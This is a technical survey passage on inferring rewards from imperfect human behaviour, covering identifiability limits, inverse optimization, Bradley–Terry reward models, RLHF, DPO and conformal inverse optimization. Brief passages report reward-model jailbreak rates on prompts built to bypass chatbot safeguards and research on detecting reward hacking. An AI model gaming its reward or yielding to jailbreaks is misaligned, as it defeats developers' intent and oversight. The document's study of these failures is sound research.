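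Different rewards can produce almost the same behaviour when a person is nearly indifferent. A driver with β = 0.5 who prefers the motorway to the town road by 0.08 minutes takes it 51 per cent of the time, and a driver with the opposite preference takes it 49 per cent. The two rewards are a distance of 1 apart, but sampling error could hide the difference in behaviour even after several hundred trips. Requiring rewards to have some minimum size doesn't help, because a reward can consist of a large constant plus a tiny preference.

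This measure treats getting a five-second preference backwards as a complete failure. That seems too harsh, but the observer can't be sure the preference is small, because a driver who cares a great deal about the difference and chooses very carelessly would also take the motorway 51 per cent of the time.

### Conditions that keep errors small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more optimistic conclusion but start with a negative result. They measure the error in a behavioural model by the KL divergence between the person's policy and the model's. For any problem with continuous actions, any data set and any assumed model, they construct a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model's and whose most likely actions are exactly the recorded ones. The squared error in the inferred reward parameters is still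 more than half of the largest possible.

The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the recorded actions. A driver might be very likely to steer at exactly 3.217 degrees and very unlikely to steer at 3.216. Hong and colleagues consider such a person implausible and rule the case out by requiring both the true and the assumed policy to be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, if someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding must never cause a switch to vanilla. Under this condition,

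expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence,

where c measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve as the parameters change. If c is 1 and the divergence is 0.02, the typical error in θ is at most about 0.2. Improving the model until the divergence is 0.01 reduces this limit to 0.14. A better model of the person therefore guarantees a better limit on the error, although halving the divergence lowers that limit by only about 30 per cent.

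In experiments with gridworlds and the Lunar Lander game, Hong and colleagues found that small divergences didn't produce large reward errors. This held for several simulated biases and for one they derived from real human demonstrations. They also describe a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, that they measure error by ordinary distance, and that they leave their main condition mostly unexamined. That condition is demanding because it requires every parameter to affect behaviour in every state. For the driver, it fails at any junction where all the routes onward have the same length and w makes no difference. It also excludes potential shaping, which changes parameters without changing behaviour, and so rules out the café example. The two sets of results are therefore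 compatible. A wrong behavioural model does limited harm if the reward family is narrow enough for behaviour to determine every parameter, but may do unlimited harm otherwise.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compares the correct model of a biased person with a model that always assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10. In randomly generated decision problems and a simulated driving task, using the wrong model reduced the accuracy of the inferred reward much more than changing the person's bias did. In one gridworld, a person who sees at most four steps ahead goes to a reward at the bottom of the grid because the reward at the top is out of sight. Under the Boltzmann model, this choice implies that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one.

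Hong and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that an observer who knows the type of a person's irrationality can infer the reward more accurately than from an optimal expert. This is plausible because an optimal choice shows only which option is better, while an error of a known kind can also show by how much. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites several other studies in which modelling a person's uncertainty or suboptimality improved the inferred reward.

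### Can behaviour separate goals from irrationality?

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose the bias themselves, so they knew the correct model. An observer of real people has to infer the bias as well as the goal. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the observer can't separate the two from behaviour alone, even with perfect information and a preference for simple explanations.

They describe a person by a reward and a planner, which is a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and reward pair explains the person if applying the planner to the reward gives the observed policy. The table lists four pairs that explain why the impatient person took the immediate reward.

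| Planner | Value now | Value later | A patient helper's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount rate 0.95, picks the best option | 1 | 1 | Now |
| Discount rate 0.5, picks the best option | 1 | 1.5 | Later |
| Takes whatever comes first | 1 | 100 | Later |
| Discount rate 0.95, picks the worst option | −1 | −1 | Later |

A helper with a discount rate of 0.95 would give the person the immediate reward under the first explanation and the later one under the other three. The argument that nothing in the behaviour favours the right explanation has six steps:

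1. For any reward, there is a planner that produces the observed policy. One such planner ignores the reward and always returns that policy.
2. Without assumptions about the planner, behaviour therefore rules out no reward at all. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.
3. The usual remedy for this kind of problem is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that writes out the planner and the reward.
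4. Anyone who has a planner and a reward can compute the policy by applying one to the other. A pair that explains the policy therefore can't be much simpler than the policy itself.
5. Some absurd pairs are almost as simple as this limit allows, because a short program can build them from the policy. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines a planner that maximizes immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. A third reverses both parts of the second. A reasonable pair also has to describe the person's real biases, which makes it more complex.
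6. Even if the reasonable pair were the simplest, its opposite would be about as simple. Reversing the reward and also reversing the planner, so that it pursues the opposite of whatever it is given, leaves the behaviour unchanged.

The reward in the second absurd pair equals the average reward that Lazzati and Metelli derived for an optimal expert, so researchers can arrive at it without intending anything absurd.

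Armstrong and Mindermann combine the second step with an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an AI system could do because of this ignorance. Whatever policy the system follows, some reward consistent with the person's behaviour would make it lose at least half as much as it possibly could. Observing the person in more environments reduces the ambiguity if the person is rational, but it doesn't necessarily help here.

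The first two steps are simple mathematics. The later ones are less secure, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a contrived language could give the reasonable pair the shortest program, and they state their results only for "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily. But this does little to help an observer, who would need to know which pair is reasonable to choose a language that favours it.

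They conclude that the observer needs what they call normative assumptions: claims about the person's reward or planner that observation can't supply.

### Assumptions that could separate them

One approach is to learn a person's biases from tasks in which the observer already knows the reward. Suppose the impatient person turns down 1.50 euros tomorrow for 1 euro today, but waits for 2.10 euros. If a euro is always worth the same to the person when it arrives, then a euro tomorrow is worth between 1/2.1 = 0.48 and 1/1.5 = 0.67 euros today. If the person then takes a reward of 1 now over an unknown one tomorrow, the observer can conclude that the later reward is worth at most 2.1. This bound is loose but consistent with the true value of 1.5. It assumes that the observer knows what money is worth to the person and that the person is equally impatient about money and other rewards.

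*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) is an early attempt at a general method for learning biases. According to Hong and colleagues, it proposes learning biases from demonstrations across similar tasks, but finds this difficult without prior knowledge. Skalse and Abate say the method learns the behavioural model and the reward in separate steps and faces significant practical challenges. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem concerns learning both at once from a single source of behaviour, so it doesn't rule out methods with separate information about one of them.

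Armstrong and Mindermann suggest using the normative assumptions that people seem to share as another source of information. People often agree when they judge someone to be irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that such shared assumptions exist. A designer could try to build these assumptions into an AI system. The system's inferences would then resemble human ones, including any errors that people share.

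Economists add assumptions about the reward in order to identify it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a condition from van der Laan and colleagues that lets the observer identify the reward exactly. The observer must know a policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. Doing nothing might be such a policy. For the entropy-maximizing expert that Cao and colleagues studied, the remaining ambiguity was one unknown number v(s) for each state. The condition supplies one equation for each state, which is enough to determine them all. However, the observer still has to assume that the person maximizes entropy and has a known discount rate. If the discount rate is wrong, the condition still yields a single reward, but an incorrect one.

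### Estimating how suboptimal a person is

Researchers in inverse optimization have mostly tried to measure how suboptimal decisions are, rather than model particular biases. In the model that Aswani calls inverse approximate optimization, a person accepts any decision whose objective value is within ε of the optimum, and the observer sees this decision with added noise. The observer has to estimate both ε and the parameters θ.

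Older methods do not separate measurement noise from people's suboptimal choices. Aswani gives an example in which a person chooses x between −1 and 1, the cost is x², and the person accepts any decision whose cost is within ε = 1 of the minimum, so every feasible decision is acceptable. If measurement noise can be as large as r, the estimates of ε from both the KKT and first-order methods eventually exceed r/3. With r = 6, the estimates exceed 2, twice the true value, and they keep growing as the measurements get noisier.

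Aswani's estimator minimizes

average squared distance from each record to the nearest explainable point + ε/n,

where n is the number of records. A point is explainable if it is an acceptable decision plus a possible amount of noise. The small penalty on ε makes the estimator choose the least suboptimality that can account for the data. Aswani proves that the estimates of ε and θ converge to their true values if the observer knows the range of the noise, ε is constant, the data can identify both quantities, and the person's choices cover the whole range of acceptable decisions.

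The last requirement excludes many systematic errors. For example, the impatient person never waits for the later reward, even though a patient observer would consider waiting acceptable. An estimator that minimizes ε would infer ε = 0 and a later reward of at most 1.05, and so would model the impatient person as perfectly rational.

### Inferring caution

An observer can mistake an attitude to risk for a preference between outcomes. Suppose a driver can take a safe road that always takes 40 minutes or a usually faster road that has taken 30 minutes on 90 per cent of past days and 90 minutes on the rest, an average of 36 minutes. If the driver chooses the safe road, an observer who assumes that the driver minimizes average time can explain the choice only by supposing that something else about the safe road is worth at least 4 minutes to the driver.

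A cautious driver might choose the safe road because past days may be a poor guide to tomorrow. One way to model this is to assume that the driver considers every distribution of travel times within a Wasserstein distance ε of the past record and plans for the worst. The worst average for the faster road is then 36 + ε minutes, up to a maximum of 90 minutes. The driver takes the safe road if ε is at least 4. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues used the radius ε to protect the observer against a small sample, but here it describes the decision-maker's caution.

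Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Revealing Decision Conservativeness Through Inverse Distributionally Robust Optimization*, show how to recover this radius from decisions. They study a power system operator who minimizes generation cost while keeping the risk of overloading the lines below 5 per cent under every distribution in the ball. Their method looks for the largest radius, up to a chosen ceiling, consistent with the observed decision. They prove that it finds the true radius exactly when the ball does not already contain every possible distribution and the limit on risk affects the decision.

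In tests on a small power network, the first condition required a radius below about 0.40. The method recovered radii from 0 to 0.2 exactly. With a radius of 0.40 or more, it returned the ceiling of 100, so the observer can tell that it failed. It failed in the same way when the lines had three times their normal capacity, which made overloading almost impossible, and when the operator had 15 or fewer past observations. On a model of the New York system with 335 generators, it found the right radius in all 48 hours tested and took an average of about 400 seconds per hour of data.

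The decisions in these tests came from the same model that the observer assumed. The observer also knew the generation costs, the constraints and the operator's past data, which made it possible to separate caution from preference. If the costs are unknown, Li and colleagues suggest estimating them together with the radius and keeping them close to an initial guess, but they don't prove that this recovers either one. Either a radius of 4 or a preference for the safe road worth 4 minutes would explain the driver's choice equally well.

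### Sets of rewards from imperfect demonstrators

Kim and colleagues don't need to specify how people make mistakes, because they keep every reward that satisfies a stated bound on each demonstrator's shortfall. The mistakes can be random or systematic and can come from habit, impatience or false beliefs, as long as the shortfall stays within the bound.

By the standards of someone with a discount rate of 0.95, the impatient person loses 0.95 × 1.5 − 1 = 0.425 by taking 1 now instead of 1.5 later. If the observer allows a loss of up to 0.5, the later reward can be worth anything up to 1.58, which includes the true value of 1.5. The observer no longer rules out the truth, but doesn't learn whether the person would be better off waiting.

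With several demonstrators, the set can become small even if none of them is close to optimal. Kim and colleagues measure the set's accuracy by the truly optimal policy's largest shortfall under any reward in the set. They prove two upper limits on this shortfall, both of which require the stated bounds to be valid.

The first limit applies when some mixture of the demonstrators' occupancy measures is close to the optimal occupancy measure. If the two differ by a total of 0.1 and the mixture's stated shortfall is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12 when rewards are scaled to sum to 1.

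The second limit does not require such closeness. It requires that, for every badly wrong reward, at least one demonstrator rules it out. That demonstrator's stated bound on how far they fall short of optimal must be nearly exact under some correct reward, and switching from that reward to the wrong one must raise the optimal policy's value by more than it raises the demonstrator's. Under the wrong reward, the demonstrator would then fall short by more than the bound allows, so that reward drops out of the set. A finite number of demonstrators can be enough to exclude all the badly wrong rewards.

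Kim and colleagues also prove that two standard alternatives can fail where their method succeeds. One is a maximum entropy method that sets each demonstrator's noise level according to the stated shortfall, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators. For each alternative, there are data sets on which the error stays fixed no matter how close the first limit is to zero.

The stated bounds serve the same purpose as Armstrong and Mindermann's normative assumptions. Limiting the impatient person's loss to 0.5 rules out the explanation in which the later reward is worth 100, because the person would then be losing 94. It doesn't rule out the explanation in which the person picks the worse of two bad options, since that choice loses only 0.05. To exclude that explanation, the observer has to assume that the person wanted the reward they took. The observer can't infer this assumption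 or the 0.5 limit from behaviour, because both concern how well people do by their own standards.

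## Pairwise comparisons and reward models for language models

Training a language model on human comparisons avoids one of these difficulties, because a rater sees a prompt and two answers and can choose only between those two. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first solves an inverse problem by fitting a reward model, usually a neural network that scores each answer, to the raters' choices. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers.

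### A feasible set of two

Suppose an answer's reward is θᵀφ, where φ lists the answer's features and θ their weights. A rater who chooses exactly and prefers answer A to answer B reveals that

θᵀz ≥ 0, where z = φ(A) − φ(B).

The weights that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, the set of points on one side of a plane through zero. Further comparisons narrow this set to a cone. Suppose the two features are accuracy and brevity, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. If a rater gives up 1 point of brevity for 2 of accuracy, then 2θ₁ ≥ θ₂. If the same rater also gives up 1 point of accuracy for 3 of brevity, then 3θ₂ ≥ θ₁. When the weights sum to 1, θ₁ is between 1/3 and 3/4, the same range as from the farmer's first planting.

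The suboptimality loss of a comparison is max(0, −θᵀz), a hinge function with its corner at zero. It is zero if θ agrees with the rater and otherwise grows with the advantage θ gives to the rejected answer. θ = 0 always minimizes it. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues propose an augmented suboptimality loss, which adds the distance between the answers. If that distance is 1, the loss becomes max(0, 1 − θᵀz), the standard hinge loss of support vector machines, and θ = 0 gives a loss of 1 instead of 0.

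Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model instead, which is Boltzmann rationality with two options. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood, log(1 + exp(−θᵀz)).

| θᵀz | Suboptimality loss | With a margin of 1 | Bradley–Terry loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.69 |
| −2 | 2 | 3 | 2.13 |

The Bradley–Terry loss is a smooth version of the first hinge. For a rater with Boltzmann parameter β, the loss divided by β exceeds the hinge by at most (log 2)/β, so the two converge as the rater approaches exact choice.

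### Choosing the questions

An observer has to wait for the driver to make informative trips, but a designer can ask the driver about specific trade-offs. After two trips, w was between 0.5 and 1. The question "Would you accept 6 extra minutes to save 8 km?" splits this range at 0.75. Ten questions that each halve the remaining range would reduce its width from 0.5 to about 0.0005, while ten more trips with trade-offs outside the range would leave it unchanged.

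Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, prove that this difference holds generally. If the learner can't choose the pairs and the answers contain no errors, their bound on the error in predicting new answers is of the same order as Fatemi and colleagues' bound for noiseless data. Recovering the weights is much harder, and for many distributions of pairs no polynomial number of comparisons is enough. A learner who chooses the pairs can recover the weights efficiently, even from noisy answers.

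Bradley–Terry noise can make prediction hard too if the learner doesn't choose the pairs, because every pair might be nearly tied and every answer close to a coin toss. Ge and colleagues cite a more favourable result by Zhu and colleagues, who showed that the learner can learn the weights efficiently without choosing the pairs if the Bradley–Terry model is correct and the pairs vary enough in every direction of the feature space.

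Operations researchers have long chosen questions adaptively. Polyhedral methods keep the set of utilities that fit the answers so far and pick the next question to shrink that set. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (2026) assumes a single true utility and no response errors, so one careless answer can permanently exclude the true utility. The paper also describes Sauré and Vielma's 2019 Bayesian method, which allows for such errors.

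### Votes and strength of feeling

Even when the options are known, a reward model can rank answers wrongly if its data come from people who want different things. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer answer A to answer B by 1 unit of utility, the other 40 per cent prefer B by 5 units, and everyone votes for the answer they prefer. A reward model fitted to the pooled votes gives A an advantage of log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. But the average utility of A relative to B is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4 units, so a developer who wanted to maximize average utility should choose B.

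More votes only make the 0.41 more precise. If the minority preferred B by 1 unit instead of 5, A would be better on average by 0.2, but the votes would be the same. The calculation also assumes that one person's unit is worth as much as another's, which we can't test from comparisons.

Pooled votes contain more information about the strength of people's preferences when people choose less consistently. Suppose everyone follows the Bradley–Terry model, with a majority that slightly prefers A and a minority that strongly prefers B. With β = 1, the majority chooses A only 73 per cent of the time and the minority almost never does, so A gets 44 per cent of the votes and the fitted reward favours B. With β = 2, people choose more consistently, and A gets 53 per cent of the votes, so the fitted reward favours A despite the minority's stronger preference.

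Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage this can do. They define distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case over populations. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with the same β. If each user makes a single comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

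(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 5, this is about 2.5, so in some population even the best method reaches only about 40 per cent of the achievable average.

Without a limit on how far training can move the model, RLHF's distortion is at least about β, which is twice the minimum for large β. Developers normally keep the model close to its pre-trained version, and under such a limit the distortion can grow exponentially in β. It has no bound if the two answers in a pair are sampled in a correlated way. Nash learning from human feedback instead seeks a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in pairwise votes. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion stays at about β/2 in all these settings. These are worst-case results, and a population whose members largely agree would lose much less.

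### Hidden context and the Borda count

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, an influential account of pooled feedback, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They prove that with unlimited data, pairs compared equally often and an unrestricted reward function, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of votes an answer wins against the others.

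A Borda ranking of two answers can depend on a third. Suppose answer C is added to A and B. The 60 per cent majority ranks A first, B second and C last, and the 40 per cent minority ranks B first, C second and A last. A wins 60 per cent of the votes against each rival, so its average is 60 per cent. B wins 40 per cent against A and 100 per cent against C, so its average is 70 per cent. Adding C therefore gives B a higher fitted reward than A, although nobody has changed how they rank A against B and nobody ranks C first.

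Pooling does no harm if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer's utility. Under mild conditions, the fit then ranks answers by average utility. The 60/40 population doesn't satisfy this condition, because one group has a small preference and the other has a large one. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context.

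They tested the idea on a public data set in which raters judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then compared each model's scores for a safe and a harmful answer to prompts designed to bypass a chatbot's safeguards. The jailbreak rate is the share of prompts for which the harmful answer scored higher.

| Reward model and training data | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
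|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard, harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distributional, both, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distributional, both, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional model predicts a range of scores for each answer, and the cautious score is near the bottom of that range. The cautious score penalizes answers on which the two kinds of judgement conflict, and it doesn't require a record of which kind produced each vote. The experiment measured which answers the reward models scored higher, not how a chatbot trained on them would behave.

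*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem about rewards that are linear in an answer's features. Convex losses make such a reward easy to fit, but for a broad class of them, the fitted reward can rank answer b above answer a even when every rater prefers a. It can also contradict a majority ranking that some linear reward would have reproduced.

### Recovering several sets of weights

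Operations researchers have found the same problem in more complex decisions. Dong and Zeng (2018), in *Inferring Parameters Through Inverse Multiobjective Optimization*, describe people who want two quantities, x₁ and x₂, to be small but weigh them differently. The constraints form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−0.2, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.2), and the best trade-offs lie on the two edges that meet at (0, 0). The observed decisions are split evenly between these two edges, on the part of each edge farther from (0, 0).

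An observer who treats them all as noisy records of one decision gets an average of (0.375, 0.375). This point is inside the triangle, so only the zero objective explains it. If the observer requires a boundary point, the nearest is (0.5, 0.5), which is optimal only for someone who wants x₁ and x₂ to be as large as possible, the opposite of everyone's actual goals.

Dong and Zeng draw many sets of weights on the objectives, compute the best decision for each set, and match every observation to the nearest of these decisions. They then adjust the shared parameters of the objectives to reduce the total squared distance between the observations and their matches. This gives a distribution of weights across the population. The method is risk consistent as the numbers of observations and sampled weights grow, provided the objectives are strongly convex and the data are bounded.

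Recovering each person's weights also requires that the data be noiseless, that each set of weights have a different best decision, and that no other parameters could produce all the same trade-offs. The last condition can fail even for simple objectives. Dong and Zeng give two pairs of quadratic objectives that lead to the same set of sensible decisions.

A planting or a portfolio shows how a person trades one goal off against another, but a vote between two answers shows only which one they prefer. Suppose half of the raters rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if all six possible rankings were equally common. Yet B is nobody's favourite in the first population and the favourite of a third of the second. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise votes can't identify the mix of preferences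 in a population, and that rankings of three or more answers are needed. In this example, linking each rater's votes would also distinguish the two populations, because half of the raters in the first prefer both A to B and B to C, compared with a sixth in the second.

### Preferences that no reward can represent

Even without a hidden minority, there may be no reward that fits a set of votes. With n answers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) points out that the model has only n − 1 free parameters. For 10 answers, the model has 9 parameters to fit 45 probabilities.

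In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) use a quantity they call triangle-curl to measure how far preferences depart from the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another is the difference between their scores. For any three answers A, B and C, the log-odds of preferring A to B, B to C and C to A therefore sum to zero, because the scores cancel. Triangle-curl is the average square of this sum over random triples, and it is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

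Votes can violate the Bradley–Terry model without being cyclic. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A to B, 60 per cent prefer B to C and 60 per cent prefer A to C. The majority ranking is clearly A, B, C, but the model requires the log-odds of A over C to equal the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs. All three are 0.41 here. If the first two figures were right, the model would require 69 per cent for A over C. When each pair is equally common, the best fit predicts 57, 57 and 63 per cent.

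Wills and colleagues separate this structural error, which is due to triangle-curl, from two others. A larger network can reduce the error from a restricted score function, and more data can reduce sampling error, but neither removes the structural error. They also prove that a model's shortfall in accuracy when predicting which answer people prefer is at most the square root of twice its excess loss, so an excess loss of 0.02 lowers accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. In the 60 per cent example, the fit has some excess loss but still ranks every pair correctly.

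When the preference model is misspecified, the fitted reward depends on which pairs the developer collected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that Bradley–Terry training finds the model with the smallest average KL divergence from the true preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. When the votes form a cycle, this weighting can determine which option gets the highest reward. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses the classic example of three groups with consistent rankings whose pooled votes favour A over B, B over C and C over A. If each majority is two thirds, the fitted reward ranks A first when the data contain hardly any comparisons of C with A, but ranks B first and A last when they contain hardly any comparisons of A with B.

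Developers can construct preference data so that the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Pukdee and colleagues show that it holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come independently from two separate sources, such as a strong and a weak language model. In that example, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of producing the answer to the weak model's. Even when the Bradley–Terry model is correct, the reward measures how the two sources differ, so it reflects what people value only if that difference does.

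### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. The developer fits the language model π to the comparisons directly, treating

λ log(π(y) / π₀(y))

as the reward of answer y, where π₀ is the model before this training and λ controls how far π can move. With a model flexible enough to represent any distribution over answers, this leads to the same result as RLHF. But a real network can represent only some distributions, so it can represent only some rewards.

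*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can happen when the language model can't represent the true reward, even if raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited. In one example, three answers have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The language model has a single parameter t, which starts at 0, and gives the answers probabilities proportional to e^t, e^(−t) and 1. It can therefore make the first answer more likely only by making the second, the best one, less likely.

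Suppose λ is 5. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third answers, DPO matches their true reward difference of 1 by setting t to 0.2. The probability of the best answer falls from 33 to 27 per cent, and the average reward falls from 1 to 0.94. If nearly all the comparisons are between the first and second answers, DPO sets t to −0.1 and the average reward rises to 1.03. RLHF with an accurate reward model would also set t to about −0.1, whichever pairs the developer sampled.

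The proposed fix, AuxDPO, adds a free parameter to the reward of each answer in the training data. A penalty keeps these parameters close to changes in reward that wouldn't affect the RLHF solution, so they can account for the part of the true reward that the model can't represent. Gopalan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on a general set of comparisons and then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions with ten options each. The original model answered 25.4 per cent of the questions correctly, rising to 27.1 per cent after DPO and 39.3 per cent after AuxDPO. On the law questions, DPO lowered the score from 27.3 to 23.6 per cent, while AuxDPO raised it to 34.5 per cent. When the training comparisons came from MMLU-Pro itself, DPO scored 46.6 per cent overall and AuxDPO scored 52.0 per cent.

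These results are consistent with the diagnosis but don't prove it, since the extra numbers might also help by absorbing labelling errors. AuxDPO also assumes that some true reward generated the votes, so it doesn't address pooled preferences that no reward fits.

Errors can enter RLHF through the reward model or the policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds the value lost by the sum of two terms. The first is the reward model's largest error in comparing two answers, and the second is the largest discrepancy between the reward model and the reward implied by the final policy. A more flexible policy can reduce only the second term.

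### Neural networks and lost guarantees

The hinge and Bradley–Terry losses are convex in the scores. They are also convex in the parameters if the scores are linear in them, but a neural network's scores usually aren't. For example, if the reward is a × b × x, with parameters a and b, and a rater prefers the answer whose x is higher by 1, the Bradley–Terry loss is 0.31 at both a = b = 1 and a = b = −1. At the midpoint, a = b = 0, it is 0.69, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends. With linear scores, the parameters that agree with the rater would form a half-space, but here they form two opposite quadrants, where a and b have the same sign, whose boundaries meet only at zero.

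| Guarantee | What it requires | With a neural reward model |
|---|---|---|
| The parameters that explain the data form a convex cone, which has an incenter | Linear reward | The set can have gaps and curved edges |
| Standard software finds the lowest loss | Loss convex in the parameters | Training may stop elsewhere |
| Error and regret bounds that depend on the number of weights | Linear reward | The proofs no longer apply |
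| The fit is the closest available Bradley–Terry model | Lowest loss reached | Holds only if training gets there |

Even for a linear reward, the bound of Fatemi and colleagues for noiseless data would be useless at this scale because it requires more than twice as many decisions as weights, or over 2 billion comparisons for a billion weights. The finite-sample bounds of Wills and colleagues cover a class of neural networks, but they apply only to the network with the lowest training loss, which a developer may not find.

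A developer can recover some of the linear theory by freezing the network and fitting only its last layer. The reward is then linear in the features that the frozen layers compute, as in the setting of Ge and colleagues, and realizability depends on whether those features include what the raters care about. A simpler safeguard is to measure the average loss on comparisons kept out of training, which requires neither linearity nor convexity. This average is a fair estimate of the loss on new comparisons, provided they come from the same raters, prompts and kinds of answer. It measures how well the model predicts votes, so it wouldn't reveal the strong minority in the 60/40 example.

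### Inferring a language model's own objective

Researchers have also applied inverse reinforcement learning to trained language models. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) recommends it for examining reward functions that are otherwise opaque. *IR³* (2026) uses a separate reward network to reconstruct the objective a model acquired through RLHF, then searches that network for features linked to reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted.

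Unlike an observer of people, an observer of a language model can compute its choice probabilities exactly, and the model's developers know what rule they trained it to follow. If training fully succeeded and the model could represent any distribution, λ log(π/π₀) would equal the reward up to a constant for each prompt. Cao and colleagues recover a reward from an entropy-maximizing expert in much the same way. But for the one-parameter model trained by RLHF on the true rewards 1, 2 and 0, the formula gives −0.5, 0.5 and 0, which puts the first answer last instead of second.

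## Acting on the recovered objective

People usually infer an objective to use it. A navigation system recommends a route, and a developer trains a language model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Researchers fit the weights by minimizing losses that measure how well past decisions score under them. Even a perfect fit doesn't guarantee that a new decision based on those weights will score well under the true ones, which is what anyone acting on them needs.

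### A perfect fit that gives bad advice

Lin, Delage and Chan (2024), in *Conformal Inverse Optimization*, demonstrate the problem with two variables:

minimize θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ subject to x₁ + ux₂ ≥ u, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ u and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 2.

Suppose a firm has to move u = 100 crates. A van trip carries 1 crate and a lorry trip carries 100. The firm makes x₁ van trips at a cost of θ₁ each and x₂ lorry trips at a cost of θ₂ each. The true costs are equal (θ₁ = θ₂ ≈ 0.71, with θ scaled to length 1), so the best plan is a single lorry trip.

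Many managers face this decision, and each acts on their own impression of the costs. In the example, the direction of the perceived weight vector is uniformly distributed between the extreme where only vans cost anything and the extreme where only lorries do. A manager sends 100 vans only if they believe a lorry trip costs more than 100 times as much as a van trip. About 1 manager in 157 believes this, and the rest send the lorry.

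An observer who minimizes the suboptimality loss looks for weights that make all these decisions optimal. If the data contain both plans, the only such weights make a lorry trip exactly 100 times as costly as a van trip. With 1,000 managers, the chance that at least one sent vans is 99.8 per cent, so the observer almost certainly arrives at this estimate. The suboptimality and predictability losses are then both zero, because both observed plans are optimal under the estimate.

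Every mixture of the two points is also optimal under the estimate, so a whole edge of the feasible set is optimal. If a planner picks a point on that edge at random, the cost is on average 35 above the true minimum of 0.71. The excess is proportional to u − 1, so it has no upper limit.

The distributionally robust estimator of Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues doesn't help. Lin and colleagues show that the same weights are still an optimal solution of the robust problem. The Wasserstein certificate limits how badly the managers' future decisions can score under the estimated weights, but not how badly the planner's decision can score under the true weights.

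### Allowing for error in the weights

The remedy is to keep a set of plausible weights and choose the decision whose worst cost over that set is lowest. Suppose the planner considers all weights within 45 degrees of the estimate. One lorry trip then costs at most 1, while 100 van trips could cost up to 71, so the planner sends the lorry and loses nothing.

A cone of only 1 degree would lead to the same choice, although the true weights are 44 degrees from the estimate. The method therefore works here even if the true weights are outside the set. It works because any error in the cost of a van trip is multiplied by 100, which makes the van plan risky under almost any uncertainty.

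In harder problems, the planner needs a way to choose the cone's width. Lin and colleagues take it from the data, using an idea from conformal prediction, a statistical method for building sets that contain the next observation with a stated probability. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the decisions into a training set and a validation set.
2. Estimate one weight vector from the training set by any method.
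3. For each validation decision, find the smallest angle between this estimate and any weights that explain the decision. Set the cone's width so that it covers a chosen share γ of these angles.
4. For each new problem, choose the decision with the lowest worst-case cost over the cone.

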